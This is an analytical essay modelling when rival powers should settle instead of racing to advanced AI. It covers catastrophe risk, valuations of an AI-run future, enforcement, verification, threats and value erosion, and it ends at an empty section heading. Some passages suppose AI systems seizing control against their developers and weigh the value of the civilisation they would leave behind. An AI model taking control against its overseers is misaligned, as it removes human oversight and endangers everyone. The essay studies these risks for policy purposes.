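| Value of an AI-run future (a) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4% | 20% | 44% |
| 0 | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 46% | 70% |
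| 0.5 | 34% | 50% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 56% | 80% |

The danger of racing stops being a reason to settle when a, the value a party would get after a catastrophe, equals p, its chance of winning. The party can expect p from a race that avoids catastrophe, so a catastrophe that also left it with p would make it no worse off. If a is greater than p, the party would demand more than p to settle. The threshold is still a = p if the settlement also carries some risk.

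A deal may still be possible when one side has passed the threshold. Suppose two rivals both set a at 0.3, with 80–20 odds and a 20% race risk. The leader needs 70%, and the weaker rival needs 22%, slightly more than its 20% chance of winning. That leaves 8% to bargain over. If both rivals use the same a, the bargaining range is x_R(1 − 2a) wide, so it disappears when a reaches 0.5, whatever the odds.

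If a is negative, an AI-run future is worse than nothing, for example because it contains more suffering than happiness. At a = −1, that future is as bad as the party's own complete victory would be good, and a party with even odds should settle for just over 20%. If that party puts a below −2, it should hand everything to its rival rather than race.

### Comparing AI systems with human rivals

So far a rival's victory has counted for nothing. It would be odd for an impartial person to see value in a civilisation of machines that had killed everyone and none in a civilisation run by a competing company or country. If resources in the rival's hands are worth v, as before, the reservation share for a safe settlement becomes

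p(1 − x_R) + x_R(a − v)/(1 − v).

When a equals v, the second term disappears, leaving the share from the basic inequality. A party with even odds in a race with a 20% risk should accept any share above 40%, whether it considers AI systems and its rival both worthless or both half as good as itself. Valuing the AI-run future raises its expected return from the race, but valuing the rival raises its return from the settlement by just as much, because the rival controls the rest.

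The utilitarians' objection therefore makes racing more attractive only to a party that expects AI systems to use the resources better than its human rival would. If v is 0.5, the risk of catastrophe stops being a reason to settle when a reaches 0.75.

The objection also applies only to catastrophes that leave capable AI systems behind. Some of the scenarios in Scripps News involve an engineered virus, and if one killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves, nothing might be left to build a civilisation. Suppose again that v is zero, that 5 percentage points of a 20% race risk come from such disasters, and that AI-run futures are worth 0.5. The average value of a catastrophe is then 0.375, and a party with even odds should accept a 47.5% share. Two such parties would have 5% to bargain over, which equals the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything.

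### Disputes about what AI systems would do

Critics reply that AI systems probably wouldn't care about the things people care about. Children inherit many of their parents' values because they share genes and a culture, and nothing comparable links humans to an arbitrary AI. Defenders of the objection answer that future systems won't be arbitrary, because people will train them on human data. That could make *a* higher, but if an AI has seized control against its developers' wishes, its training has already failed in an important way.

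Another dispute is whether the AIs would be conscious. If none of them could feel anything, most utilitarians would value their civilisation at zero, however advanced it was. The defenders note that many longtermists are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a mind computes, not what it is made of. They also expect economic pressure to produce AI agents with complex preferences, and argue that fears of AI takeover already assume such agents. A critic replies that a system can pursue goals without having preferences that matter morally. Better science may show what goals AI systems have, but whether goals matter without feelings is a moral question.

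Both sides agree that the uncertainty is great but draw different conclusions from it. One critic wants wide error bars and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the two civilisations would be comparable. The defenders say an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than a human one, so people should suspend judgement. A linear valuer deciding whether to settle can't suspend judgement, because the rule requires an average value for a.

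Suppose a party thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI systems would be conscious, and values their civilisation at 0.3 if they are and at zero if they are not. The average is 0.15, which raises the reservation share in the 50–50 race from 40% to 43%. If the party instead sees a 40% chance of the outcome worth 0.3 and a 10% chance of vast suffering worth −1, the average falls to 0.02 and the share to 40.4%, because the possible suffering offsets most of the value of the more likely good outcome.

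MacAskill and Assadi's doubts about moral convergence also apply here. If the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, *a* would probably be close to zero for an AI civilisation with unfamiliar goals, as *v* could be for a human rival.

### Disputes about what matters

Some people would prefer human civilisation to continue even if they knew that an AI civilisation would contain just as much welfare. One critic openly shares this preference, saying that humanity's survival is a significant part of what he values. Someone with this preference can consistently set *a* near zero, whatever we learn about AI consciousness. The utilitarians who raise the objection agree that the position is coherent but deny that it is impartial.

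Other critics think people cannot judge a civilisation impartially, only by their own values, so a future that no longer reflects those values is worse by definition. The defenders ask whose values these are, since an individual, the present generation and all future humans may want different things. They also say that standard utilitarianism treats the capacity for welfare, not species, as morally relevant. The critics consider drawing the line at the capacity for welfare as much a choice as drawing it around humanity.

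Another reply appeals to obligations between generations. On this view, people alive now inherited their institutions and owe something to their successors, so they have no right to give the future away to machines. A person could accept this without disputing how happy the machines would be.

A defender offers a thought experiment to show that most people don't care so much about the species. In one future, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and conscious aliens then inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. The defender suspects that most people would choose the first, and may well be right. But existing people's lives are also extremely different in the two futures, so that choice would suggest only that the species' survival isn't people's overriding concern, and they could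 still care about it a good deal.

The defenders oppose extinction because it would kill everyone alive. But if that is the main harm, deaths during a delay count heavily against waiting, as they do on the person-affecting view. One defender estimates that about 680 million people whom AI might have saved, roughly 8.3% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. If future lives counted for nothing, reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would not make up for those deaths.

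Rivals who disagree about a can still bargain. Suppose they have even odds and a 20% race risk, and each again places no value on the other's victory. One sets a at 0.5 and would accept a share of at least 50%, while the other sets it at −1 and would accept at least 20%. That leaves 30% to divide, and the Nash solution gives the first 65% and the second 35%. As when rivals disagree about the risk, the party more worried about catastrophe gets the smaller share, so it has a reason to understate its concern.

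## Moorhouse's US–China resource-sharing deal, recalculated for linear valuers

The case for the settlement that Moorhouse sketches between the United States and China depends a lot on the parties' attitude to risk. In Forethought's example, each power now controls 10 units of resources, and both agree that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 units each.

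Moorhouse assumes that each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the resources it controls. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble averages 2, the same as 100 certain units. Each power would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble, and the deal offers fifty times that. Once both have their 100 units, another 9,800 remain to bargain over. A half share has a utility of about 3.7, so a power would refuse it only if its chance of winning was above roughly 92%. An even split is therefore feasible whenever p is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

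### What the deal is worth to a linear valuer

Moorhouse doesn't calculate what this deal would be worth to powers that value resources linearly, but we can do so from his figures. For them, the gamble of racing is worth 5,000.5 units (half of 10,000 plus half of 1), while the deal is worth 5,000. The half-unit difference arises only because the deal leaves out the single unit that the loser of a race would keep. Apart from that difference, linear valuers are indifferent between racing and the deal that had seemed fifty times better.

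Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both powers with nothing. The gamble's expected value falls to about 4,500 units, about 500 less than a safe half share. But a linear valuer would accept half only if its win probability was below about 0.56, so both powers would accept an even split only if each power's win probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56.

The table compares logarithmic and linear valuers as one power pulls ahead. The logarithmic columns leave out the risk of catastrophe, as Moorhouse does, while the linear columns include the 10% risk from racing.

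| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share, logarithmic | Left to bargain over, logarithmic | Leader's minimum share, linear | Left to bargain over, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 81% | 10% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% | 85.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 89% | 10% |

In the last row the linear leader asks for slightly less than the logarithmic one, but only because the logarithmic leader faces no danger. If it faced the same 10% risk and considered a catastrophe no worse than losing, it would accept 37%. (Some assumption of this kind is necessary. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a party that took this utility function literally would accept any terms to avoid the slightest chance of ending with nothing.)

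### When only one side is averse to risk

Even when a race is perfectly safe, a linear valuer can gain by selling insurance to a rival that dislikes risk. Moorhouse gives an example with two people, Annie, who values resources linearly, and Bob, who values them logarithmically. The future is equally likely to be rich or poor, and each of them will have 100 units if it is rich and 10 if it is poor. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. The trade raises Annie's average holding from 55 units to 66. Bob valued his original prospects as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values his new ones as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

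The same trade is possible between the two powers. If one values resources linearly and the other logarithmically, with even odds of winning a race and no risk of catastrophe, the linear power needs just over 5,000 units to accept a deal and the logarithmic power needs 100. That leaves almost half of the resources to bargain over. The Nash bargaining solution gives the linear power about 86% and the logarithmic power about 14%, and both greatly prefer this to racing.

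A longtermist facing a cautious government may therefore have a strong reason to settle even without fearing catastrophe. But the cautious government would get much better terms if it could convince the longtermist that it also values resources linearly, so neither side can simply take the other's word about its preferences.

### How long the parties can wait

Moorhouse argues that risk-averse powers stand to lose by delaying a deal. If both agree on today's odds, neither can expect them to move in a particular direction, because their estimate already includes any shift they can foresee. But the surplus from a deal falls more when the odds move away from 50–50 than it rises when they move back. Suppose news is equally likely to change a power's chance of winning from 50% to 90% or to 10%. Either way, the surplus drops from 9,800 units to about 6,000. Starting from 80%, with equal chances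 of moving to 95% or 65%, it falls from about 8,400 units to an average of 6,600.

Because waiting destroys some of the surplus, the weaker side can offer the leader a large enough share to make signing at once worthwhile. If the split were fixed, the leader would have a reason to hold out, even though the weaker side would want to sign early.

Linear valuers don't have this reason to hurry. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a power with even odds of winning needs at least 45% of all resources to prefer a deal. If its chance of winning rises to 90% or falls to 10%, it needs 81% or 9%, which still averages 45%. News about who is winning changes the terms of the deal but not how much the two powers gain from it overall. Even a power that was certain to win unless a catastrophe occurred would accept 90%, because it would still face the 10% risk.

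The linear surplus shrinks as the parties get through the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers the AI Futures Project's scenario of an 18-month race with a 75% risk of catastrophe, and places three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. A safe settlement at the start would save 75% of all resources in expectation. If the parties instead planned to settle after 15 months, they would face a 29% chance of catastrophe before signing. The settlement would then avoid a remaining risk of 65%, so from the start of the race the late deal is worth about 46% of all resources. The linear valuer's deadline is therefore when the parties run most of the risk, which may be well after one side has taken a clear lead.

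Waiting can even help if nobody knows which course is safer. Suppose there is an even chance that racing is 15 percentage points more dangerous than settling and an even chance that it is 5 points less dangerous. Signing now would save 5% of all resources on average. If the parties could first find out which course is safer, they would settle only in the first case and save 7.5% on average. Waiting helps only if the research adds little danger.

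After a safe victory, a winner who cares only about its own share has nothing to gain from a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse made this point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that the powers should commit to a deal in advance because each prefers a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. A linear valuer has no such preference, but it has the same reason to sign any deal before the winner is safe. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse's summary of his paper, a reader suggests that some kinds of agents could share resources afterwards on the terms they would have agreed to beforehand. Rivals could rely on this only if each was confident that the other reasoned that way.

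### Why a signed deal may not hold

Once a power believes it could take nearly everything by breaking the agreement, it has a strong reason to do so, and no higher authority can stop it. Moorhouse thinks sanctions and damage to a state's reputation would matter little compared with that gain.

Linear valuers would be more tempted to break the deal. Suppose each power holds 5,000 units and one can try to seize the other's share, but would be left with 1 unit if it failed. A logarithmic valuer would try only if its chance of success exceeded about 92%, while a linear valuer would try whenever the chance was better than even. Smaller changes could also undermine the deal before either side was strong enough to seize anything. If two linear valuers agreed on an even split and one later found that it had a 70% chance of winning a race that carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would expect to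 get 63% of all resources by racing, compared with 50% by keeping the deal.

A lopsided settlement between a linear power and a cautious one would be harder to upset. If the linear power held 86% of the resources, it would prefer to break the settlement only if it had better than an 86% chance of seizing the rest. Its cautious rival would need about a 78% chance.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, a penalty for breaking a promise deters an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. In Moorhouse's example, that is 5,000 units, or half of all future resources. Paying a large sum in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive state would gladly pay it too and break its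 promise later. A government's intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or because the power tempts the current ones.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh stakes as high as a state's survival. But it considers a race in which trust might be enough to make both sides hold back, whereas linear valuers who place no value on a rival's victory would need more than trust.

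### Moorhouse's proposals for enforcement

One way to make the deal hold is to avoid any single moment when either side could take everything. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers grow in proportion, and that each retaliate whenever the other exceeds its share. This can work if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive and both care enough about the future. Impartial longtermists easily meet the last condition. To make a decisive violation less likely, each power could keep a way of disabling the other's AI, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable.

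Observing each other's strength may be the hardest part. Moorhouse acknowledges that a power might secretly build what it needed to break away. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI isn't easy to count the way planes and missiles are, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two honest governments could therefore disagree about whether their power was still balanced.

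Another proposal is to have AI systems enforce the deal against the side that built them. A power could give such systems the ability to damage its own assets if it cheated, or to retaliate against a rival in proportion to the violation, even if its leaders no longer wanted to. The rival would have to verify that the systems would do this, which means inspecting software instead of observing military strength. Rendall and colleagues add that if advanced AI makes binding commitments possible, states could also use them for coercion.

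Patell and Guest discuss similar devices. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would avoid one weakness of ordinary deposits: a state could wait until it got its money back and then attack. But a deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with advanced AI, and that country might be able to take its chips back by force. It could also build new AI systems that the agreement didn't constrain. Patell and Guest consider these mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them now.

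The powers could instead build an enforcer together. Moorhouse imagines a joint military force, controlled by AI systems, that would uphold the treaty. Historically, any enforcer strong enough to do this would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but he thinks a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof. Merging some functions would also give each side more to lose from a breach, as European states found when they combined their trade policies and currencies. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries jointly back one leading developer. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* goes further, suggesting a single superintelligence built by agreement to pursue the good, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Joint development particularly suits linear valuers because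 it removes the race itself, and their gains come from avoiding the race.

Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal is possible but "more hopeful than not". He expects a combination of methods would work best, though the officials in charge might find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

### Deals that cover only some resources

To make agreement easier, Moorhouse also suggests limiting a deal to certain resources or giving it an expiry date. Suppose the powers share half of the 10,000 units equally and race for the other half. The winner ends up with 7,500 units and the loser with 2,500. For a logarithmic valuer with even odds and no risk of catastrophe, this is worth the same as getting about 4,300 units for certain, compared with 100 from racing for everything. A linear valuer gains nothing, because its expected share is the same as before and the race is just as dangerous.

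A side that values resources linearly would gain from a partial deal if the smaller prize for winning made the racers more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams whose race carries a 20% risk will both take full precautions if the loser gets at least a sixth of everything. Sharing half the resources equally gives the loser a quarter, so in that model the partial deal would remove the danger and raise each side's expected share from 40% to 50%. Linear valuers should therefore judge a partial deal by its effect on the race rather than by how much it protects the loser.

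An expiry date could encourage racing. Moorhouse gives the example of a deal covering only resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, and notes that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30. But if one side was stronger when the deal expired, it would demand better terms, so both might race beforehand to improve their position. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, raises a similar concern about treaties that cap the computing power used to train AI. Developers confident that such a treaty would end could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development. For linear valuers, a temporary deal that ended in the original race would only postpone the danger, unless they used the time to make AI safer.

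### How likely the deal must be to hold

Moorhouse points out that an attractive deal needn't be certain to work, but gives no figure for how reliable it must be. Let h be the probability that the deal holds. If a betrayed party gets nothing, a safe settlement is worth hs to it, and a linear valuer should accept when

s > p(1 − x_R)/h.

If both sides are equally likely to win a race that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a half share is worth accepting only if h, the chance that the deal is honored, is above 0.8. If the risk is 10%, h must be above 0.9. An even split at even odds is therefore worth accepting only if the chance of betrayal is smaller than the risk of catastrophe from racing. A logarithmic valuer in Moorhouse's example would accept half if h was above about 0.54, even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe.

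The requirement is lower if a failed deal leaves the party with something. Let b be the share it would then expect. It should accept when

hs + (1 − h)b > p(1 − x_R).

If the deal simply breaks down and the same race begins, b equals p(1 − x_R), and any chance of success is worth taking as long as s is above the reservation share. With a 20% race risk and only a 10% chance that an even split will hold, signing is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41, slightly more than the 0.40 from racing at once. The expected gain shrinks in proportion to h, however, so a party with more modest aims might not find the deal worth negotiating.

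The table gives the lowest h at which a linear valuer with even odds should accept a safe half share.

| Expected share if the deal fails (b) | 10% race risk | 20% race risk | 50% race risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | any |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | any | any |

A failed agreement would often leave a party somewhere between ruin and a fresh start. If its rival cheated for a while before the deal collapsed, the party might have only a 25% chance of winning a race that still carried a 20% risk. That race would be worth 0.2 to the party, so h would have to exceed two-thirds.

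A withdrawal clause can help because it gives a dissatisfied power an alternative to cheating. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty on computing power, about as long as the quickest frontier data centre took to build. Notice would let the other side resume development before it fell too far behind, which would raise b.

The calculation so far leaves out the party's own chance of gaining from a betrayal. Betrayal transfers resources from one side to the other, and a linear valuer cares only about its expected share. Suppose two powers split everything equally, and each has a 10% chance of later seizing the whole. Each side's expected share is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, the same as under a deal that was certain to hold. A logarithmic valuer would value the same prospect at about 2,300 units, less than half of the 5,000 it was promised. Distrust therefore prevents a deal between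 linear valuers mainly if each side thinks it is the more likely victim, or if a breach would bring back the risk of catastrophe.

### Detecting a violation in time

Whether a violation ruins the other party or restarts the race depends largely on how soon that party finds out. Gan models this for a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. If one side secretly resumes and the other detects it in time, both race. If not, the cheater wins control. In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both keep to the pause, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race. Racing is so much worse for the cheater than keeping to the pause that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

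Gan's governments also value survival under a rival's control and care about the cost of development. For a linear valuer who cares only about its share, mutual restraint with an equal division is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, successful cheating is worth 0.80, and an even race is worth 0.30. The chance of timely detection must then be at least 70% to deter cheating, which takes about three times as much monitoring.

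The time available for detection also shrinks. Both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it. Gan's governments would stop paying for enough monitoring after about 19 months. The expense would hardly matter to a linear valuer with 15% of all resources at stake, but to have a 70% chance of catching the follower in time two years into the pause, inspectors would still need to discover violations in less than five months on average.

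If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind in capability, it needs even less time to catch up, only 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Moorhouse's risk-averse powers gain most from a deal when their chances are even, but the deal may also be hardest to police when the contest is close.

Detection deters cheating only if the other side would respond. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a full race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a leader who values survival under a victorious rival would at first rather let the cheat win than restart the race. A linear valuer who considers a rival's victory worthless would restart it, since even a 10% chance of winning everything is better than nothing. Its threat to race is therefore more credible, but carrying it out would be extremely dangerous for everyone.

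It is uncertain how well inspectors could do this in practice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders can detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. It doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after they found a violation. Gan's numbers are all illustrative, so they don't give a value of h for a real treaty.

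### Deciding before anyone knows enough

Even an enforceable deal could be a mistake. Moorhouse mainly worries that people would make permanent decisions before they understood what they were giving up. When the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

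The insurance deal between a linear power and a cautious one carries a similar danger. A government that cares about its citizens' comfort might happily accept 14% of the universe, then come to value resources linearly and regret giving up most of its future for too little. It would then have more reason to break the deal, since it would risk its secure 14% for any chance above 14% of taking everything.

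Moorhouse suggests capping how much of the future people can sign away, and letting a trusted future AI cancel deals that were unwise given what the parties knew when they made them. Cancelling a deal between rival powers before either had won would return them to a race in which both still had a chance, but cancelling it after one had gained a decisive strategic advantage would leave the other with whatever the winner chose to give.

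## What a share is worth after the settlement

Controlling half of all future resources may be worth more or less than half as much as controlling all of them. Two rivals who divide these resources could still trade, make threats or go on competing, and each of these would change what a party can achieve with its share. The basic inequality leaves this out by assuming that a party with a tenth of the resources can achieve a tenth of what it could with all of them.

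MacAskill and Moorhouse examine trade between people with different values in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They expect large gains in many cases, because groups may want different kinds of resources, in different places and at different times, and some will accept risks that others won't. But they consider mutual gains "especially unlikely" if the prevailing views are linear in resources and don't discount the future. Two rivals of this kind can't trade over timing or risk, since both are perfectly patient and neither minds a gamble. Each wants as much as possible of whatever serves its own ideal most cheaply. (People whose wants are easily satisfied could be a further source of gain, since they might give up distant galaxies in return for a good life close to home.)

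Linear preferences may also become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population, so they would make up about 10% of that group if they were 1% of everyone.

### Uses of resources that serve two ideals

Two linear valuers can still gain from trade if they find what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both of their ideals. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of very blissful and very wise people. This works only if pursuing one aim doesn't interfere much with the other. If the most efficient ways to produce bliss and wisdom are both highly specific, a compromise could be poor at producing either.

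Rivals with similar values may find it harder to satisfy both sides than rivals with very different values. If two people think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, no activity would satisfy both. Either of them might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist.

Suppose a hybrid good is worth c to each party per unit of resources, where a unit spent on the party's own ideal is worth 1. If two parties split one unit equally and each spends its half on its own ideal, each gets 0.5. If they spend the whole unit on the hybrid, each gets c, so both gain when c is above 0.5. According to a footnote in *Convergence and Compromise*, the vast majority of experiences probably produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones do. A use of resources that wasn't chosen to serve a party's ideal would therefore usually be worth less than 0.5 to that party,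 and a hybrid has to be worth more than 0.5 to both. Even a perfect hybrid, with c equal to 1, would only double what each party gets.

Two linear valuers with unrelated ideals therefore gain from settling mainly by avoiding catastrophe. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a safe settlement saves 20% of all resources in expectation. A hybrid worth 0.52 to each party would add the equivalent of only another 4%.

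### Goods that many people value a little

Forethought's essay on moral public goods argues that the gains can be larger. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and other people's simulations hardly at all. If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets a value of 1. If everyone chooses consensium, each person values all million galaxies at 0.001 each, for a total of 1,000.

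A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and it benefits all of them whether or not they help fund it. If N parties have equal resources, and each values resources spent on the good at c times the same resources spent on what it wants most, they all gain from funding the good together when c is greater than 1/N. That threshold is one in a million for a million people, but 0.5 for two. In the essay's example, a good called consensium, c is 0.001. Two rivals who spent everything on it would each get 0.001, instead of the 0.5 each would get by spending its half on what it wants most.

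The number of people who control each side's share could matter a great deal. If one ruler controls each half, the two will fund a common good only if each values it more than half as much as their own ideal. If each half belongs to a billion people who can tax themselves, they might fund something that each values only slightly. The essay therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping governments that can make people contribute.

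But much of this gain doesn't require a settlement between rival powers, because the winner of a race could also distribute resources among its own people and tax them. In the essay's example, a nationalist who values national benefits a hundred times as much as consensium would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. If both powers would fund the same common good, each would also benefit from the other's victory. Racing would then be worth c(1 − x_R) to everyone and settling would be worth c(1 − x_S), so the only remaining reason to settle would be a lower risk of catastrophe.

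The essay also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds. Someone who believes the universe contains vast numbers of people who reason as they do could treat their own choice to fund the common good as evidence that those others fund it too, which could make funding it look extraordinarily worthwhile. Forethought observes that this applies even to a world dictator, so a person who accepts the argument has the same reason to fund common goods after winning a race as after settling.

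### A common good for two rivals

If two rivals have a common good that passes the test, it can change their decision. If c is 0.6, devoting everything to the common good gives each party 0.6, compared with 0.5 from taking half for itself and 0.4 from an even race with a 20% risk of catastrophe. As with Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, settling would be worthwhile even if the race were perfectly safe.

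The same test applies when the division is unequal. Suppose a party with an 80% chance of winning negotiates 74% of the resources, leaving its rival 26%. Devoting everything to the common good would give the stronger party only 0.6, less than the 0.74 it would get from spending its share on its own ideal. But if it kept 35% of all resources for its own ideal and the two parties devoted the other 65% to the common good, it would still get 0.35 + 0.39 = 0.74. Its rival would get 0.39 instead of 0.26, so the rival could give the stronger party a little more and still be much better off.

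Each side would be tempted to cheat. If both have equal halves and one spends its half on its own ideal while the other funds the common good, the cheater gets 0.5 from its own half and 0.3 from the other's, for a total of 0.8, while the honest party gets only 0.3. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem in large groups. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, while one that requires only 90% gives each person a reason to let others contribute instead. Two rivals have an easier task because each knows that the deal will collapse if it refuses to sign.

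It is hard to find a common good worth more than half as much as each side's own ideal. Forethought considers it plausible that people will value their private projects thousands or millions of times as much as shared ones, which would put c far too low for a deal between two rulers. Two impartial longtermists who disagree only about which happy lives are best might do better, but even small differences about what is best could make c low. The essay also acknowledges that people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to shared causes, regardless of how much it achieves. If that continues, people would not spend more on common goods when cooperation makes them cheaper.

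MacAskill thinks trade and compromise are the most likely way to get close to an ideal future. He once estimated that, if we survive, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. In a newsletter summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he raises this to 5–10%, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering. But his estimate includes trade with everybody, and he lists linear preferences among the main obstacles, so it doesn't suggest that two rivals with linear preferences would gain much by trading with each other.

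### Threats

A rival that controls half the universe could also use its share for extortion. Suppose one party cares a great deal about animals and the other doesn't. The second could threaten to mistreat enormous numbers of animals unless the first hands over some of its resources. In an ordinary trade, both sides think the deal leaves the world no worse. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the victim of a threat, whether or not it gives in, will probably think the world is worse than if the other party had never existed.

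Advanced technology could make the problem worse, because the binding commitments that would help rivals keep a settlement could also make their threats believable. A party that gives up a fifth of its resources to avoid harm has lost a fifth of what it bargained for, even if nobody carries out the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to threats.

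Threats can be far more destructive when someone carries them out. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a future in which carrying out threats uses up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because they do harm. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, the harm from that 1% outweighs all the good from the other 99%.

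The same calculation applies to a party with half of all resources whose rival spends part of the other half on harming what the party cares about. If the party gives the harm the same weight as its own achievements, the rival would have to spend 20% of its half to cancel a fifth of the party's value. If the party gives harm 100 times as much weight, 0.2% is enough, and 1% cancels all of the value. Views that put preventing suffering first could give harm this much weight. Views that treat good and bad equally could lead to the same result if some bad things take far fewer resources to produce than anything good.

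Rivals can also make threats before they settle. Suppose that in an even race with a 20% risk of catastrophe, one side threatens to do harm if it wins, and the other side considers that harm a quarter as bad as its own complete victory would be good. Each side has a 40% chance of winning, so the threat lowers the value of racing for the threatened side from 0.40 to 0.30. The smallest share that side would accept falls to 30%, and the Nash split moves from 50–50 to 45–55 in favor of the side making the threat. Threats can therefore make a party more willing to settle while also giving it a worse deal.

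MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how likely any of this is, and say they haven't studied threats closely. There is little public research on threats, partly because people fear that spreading knowledge of the subject could make threats more common.

### Competition and the erosion of values

Even if neither side threatens the other, competition could gradually change how they use their resources. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture, which supported more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but hunter-gatherers who preferred their own way of life still had to move,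 die or take up farming.

Something similar could happen after a settlement. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might lose any trait that doesn't help them compete, possibly including consciousness. Space colonists who spend a galaxy's resources on happy lives might lose out to colonists who spend them only on reaching more galaxies. Assadi uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the possibility that competitive pressures permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve.

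Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent this in principle:

- a world government that bans practices people don't want, however competitive they are
- strong coordination between independent powers
- a large military advantage for defenders, which would let each group ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, if the chance of having no world government is 70%, the chance of then having no strong coordination is 50%, and the chance of then having no strong defensive advantage is 40%, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14%. (These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't supply his own.) This risk gives a linear valuer a reason to race, because a victor with total control could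 act as a world government, while two powers that divide the future must rely on coordination or defence.

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is waste that everybody would like to avoid, such as two powers burning huge amounts of resources to claim galaxies first when both would prefer to go more slowly. Linear valuers have an especially strong reason to agree on a slower pace, because the race uses up resources they both want.

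The other problem is that good values might be inherently less competitive. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can copy everything its opponent does until it is time to use the resources. But Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one, which a utilitarian couldn't copy without destroying what it hoped to use. An agreement to slow down would offer them nothing, because rapid consumption is their goal. Good agents may have other disadvantages, such as a refusal to lie, fragile humans to protect, or a wish to think carefully before acting.

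It isn't clear how much value such competition would destroy. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to be extremely intelligent and build spaceships, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself might be conscious. A world of locusts might then contain much experience, though he thinks it could also be very bad. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and puts the expected loss from leaving locusts unconstrained at about 20%.

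### How much loss a settlement can bear

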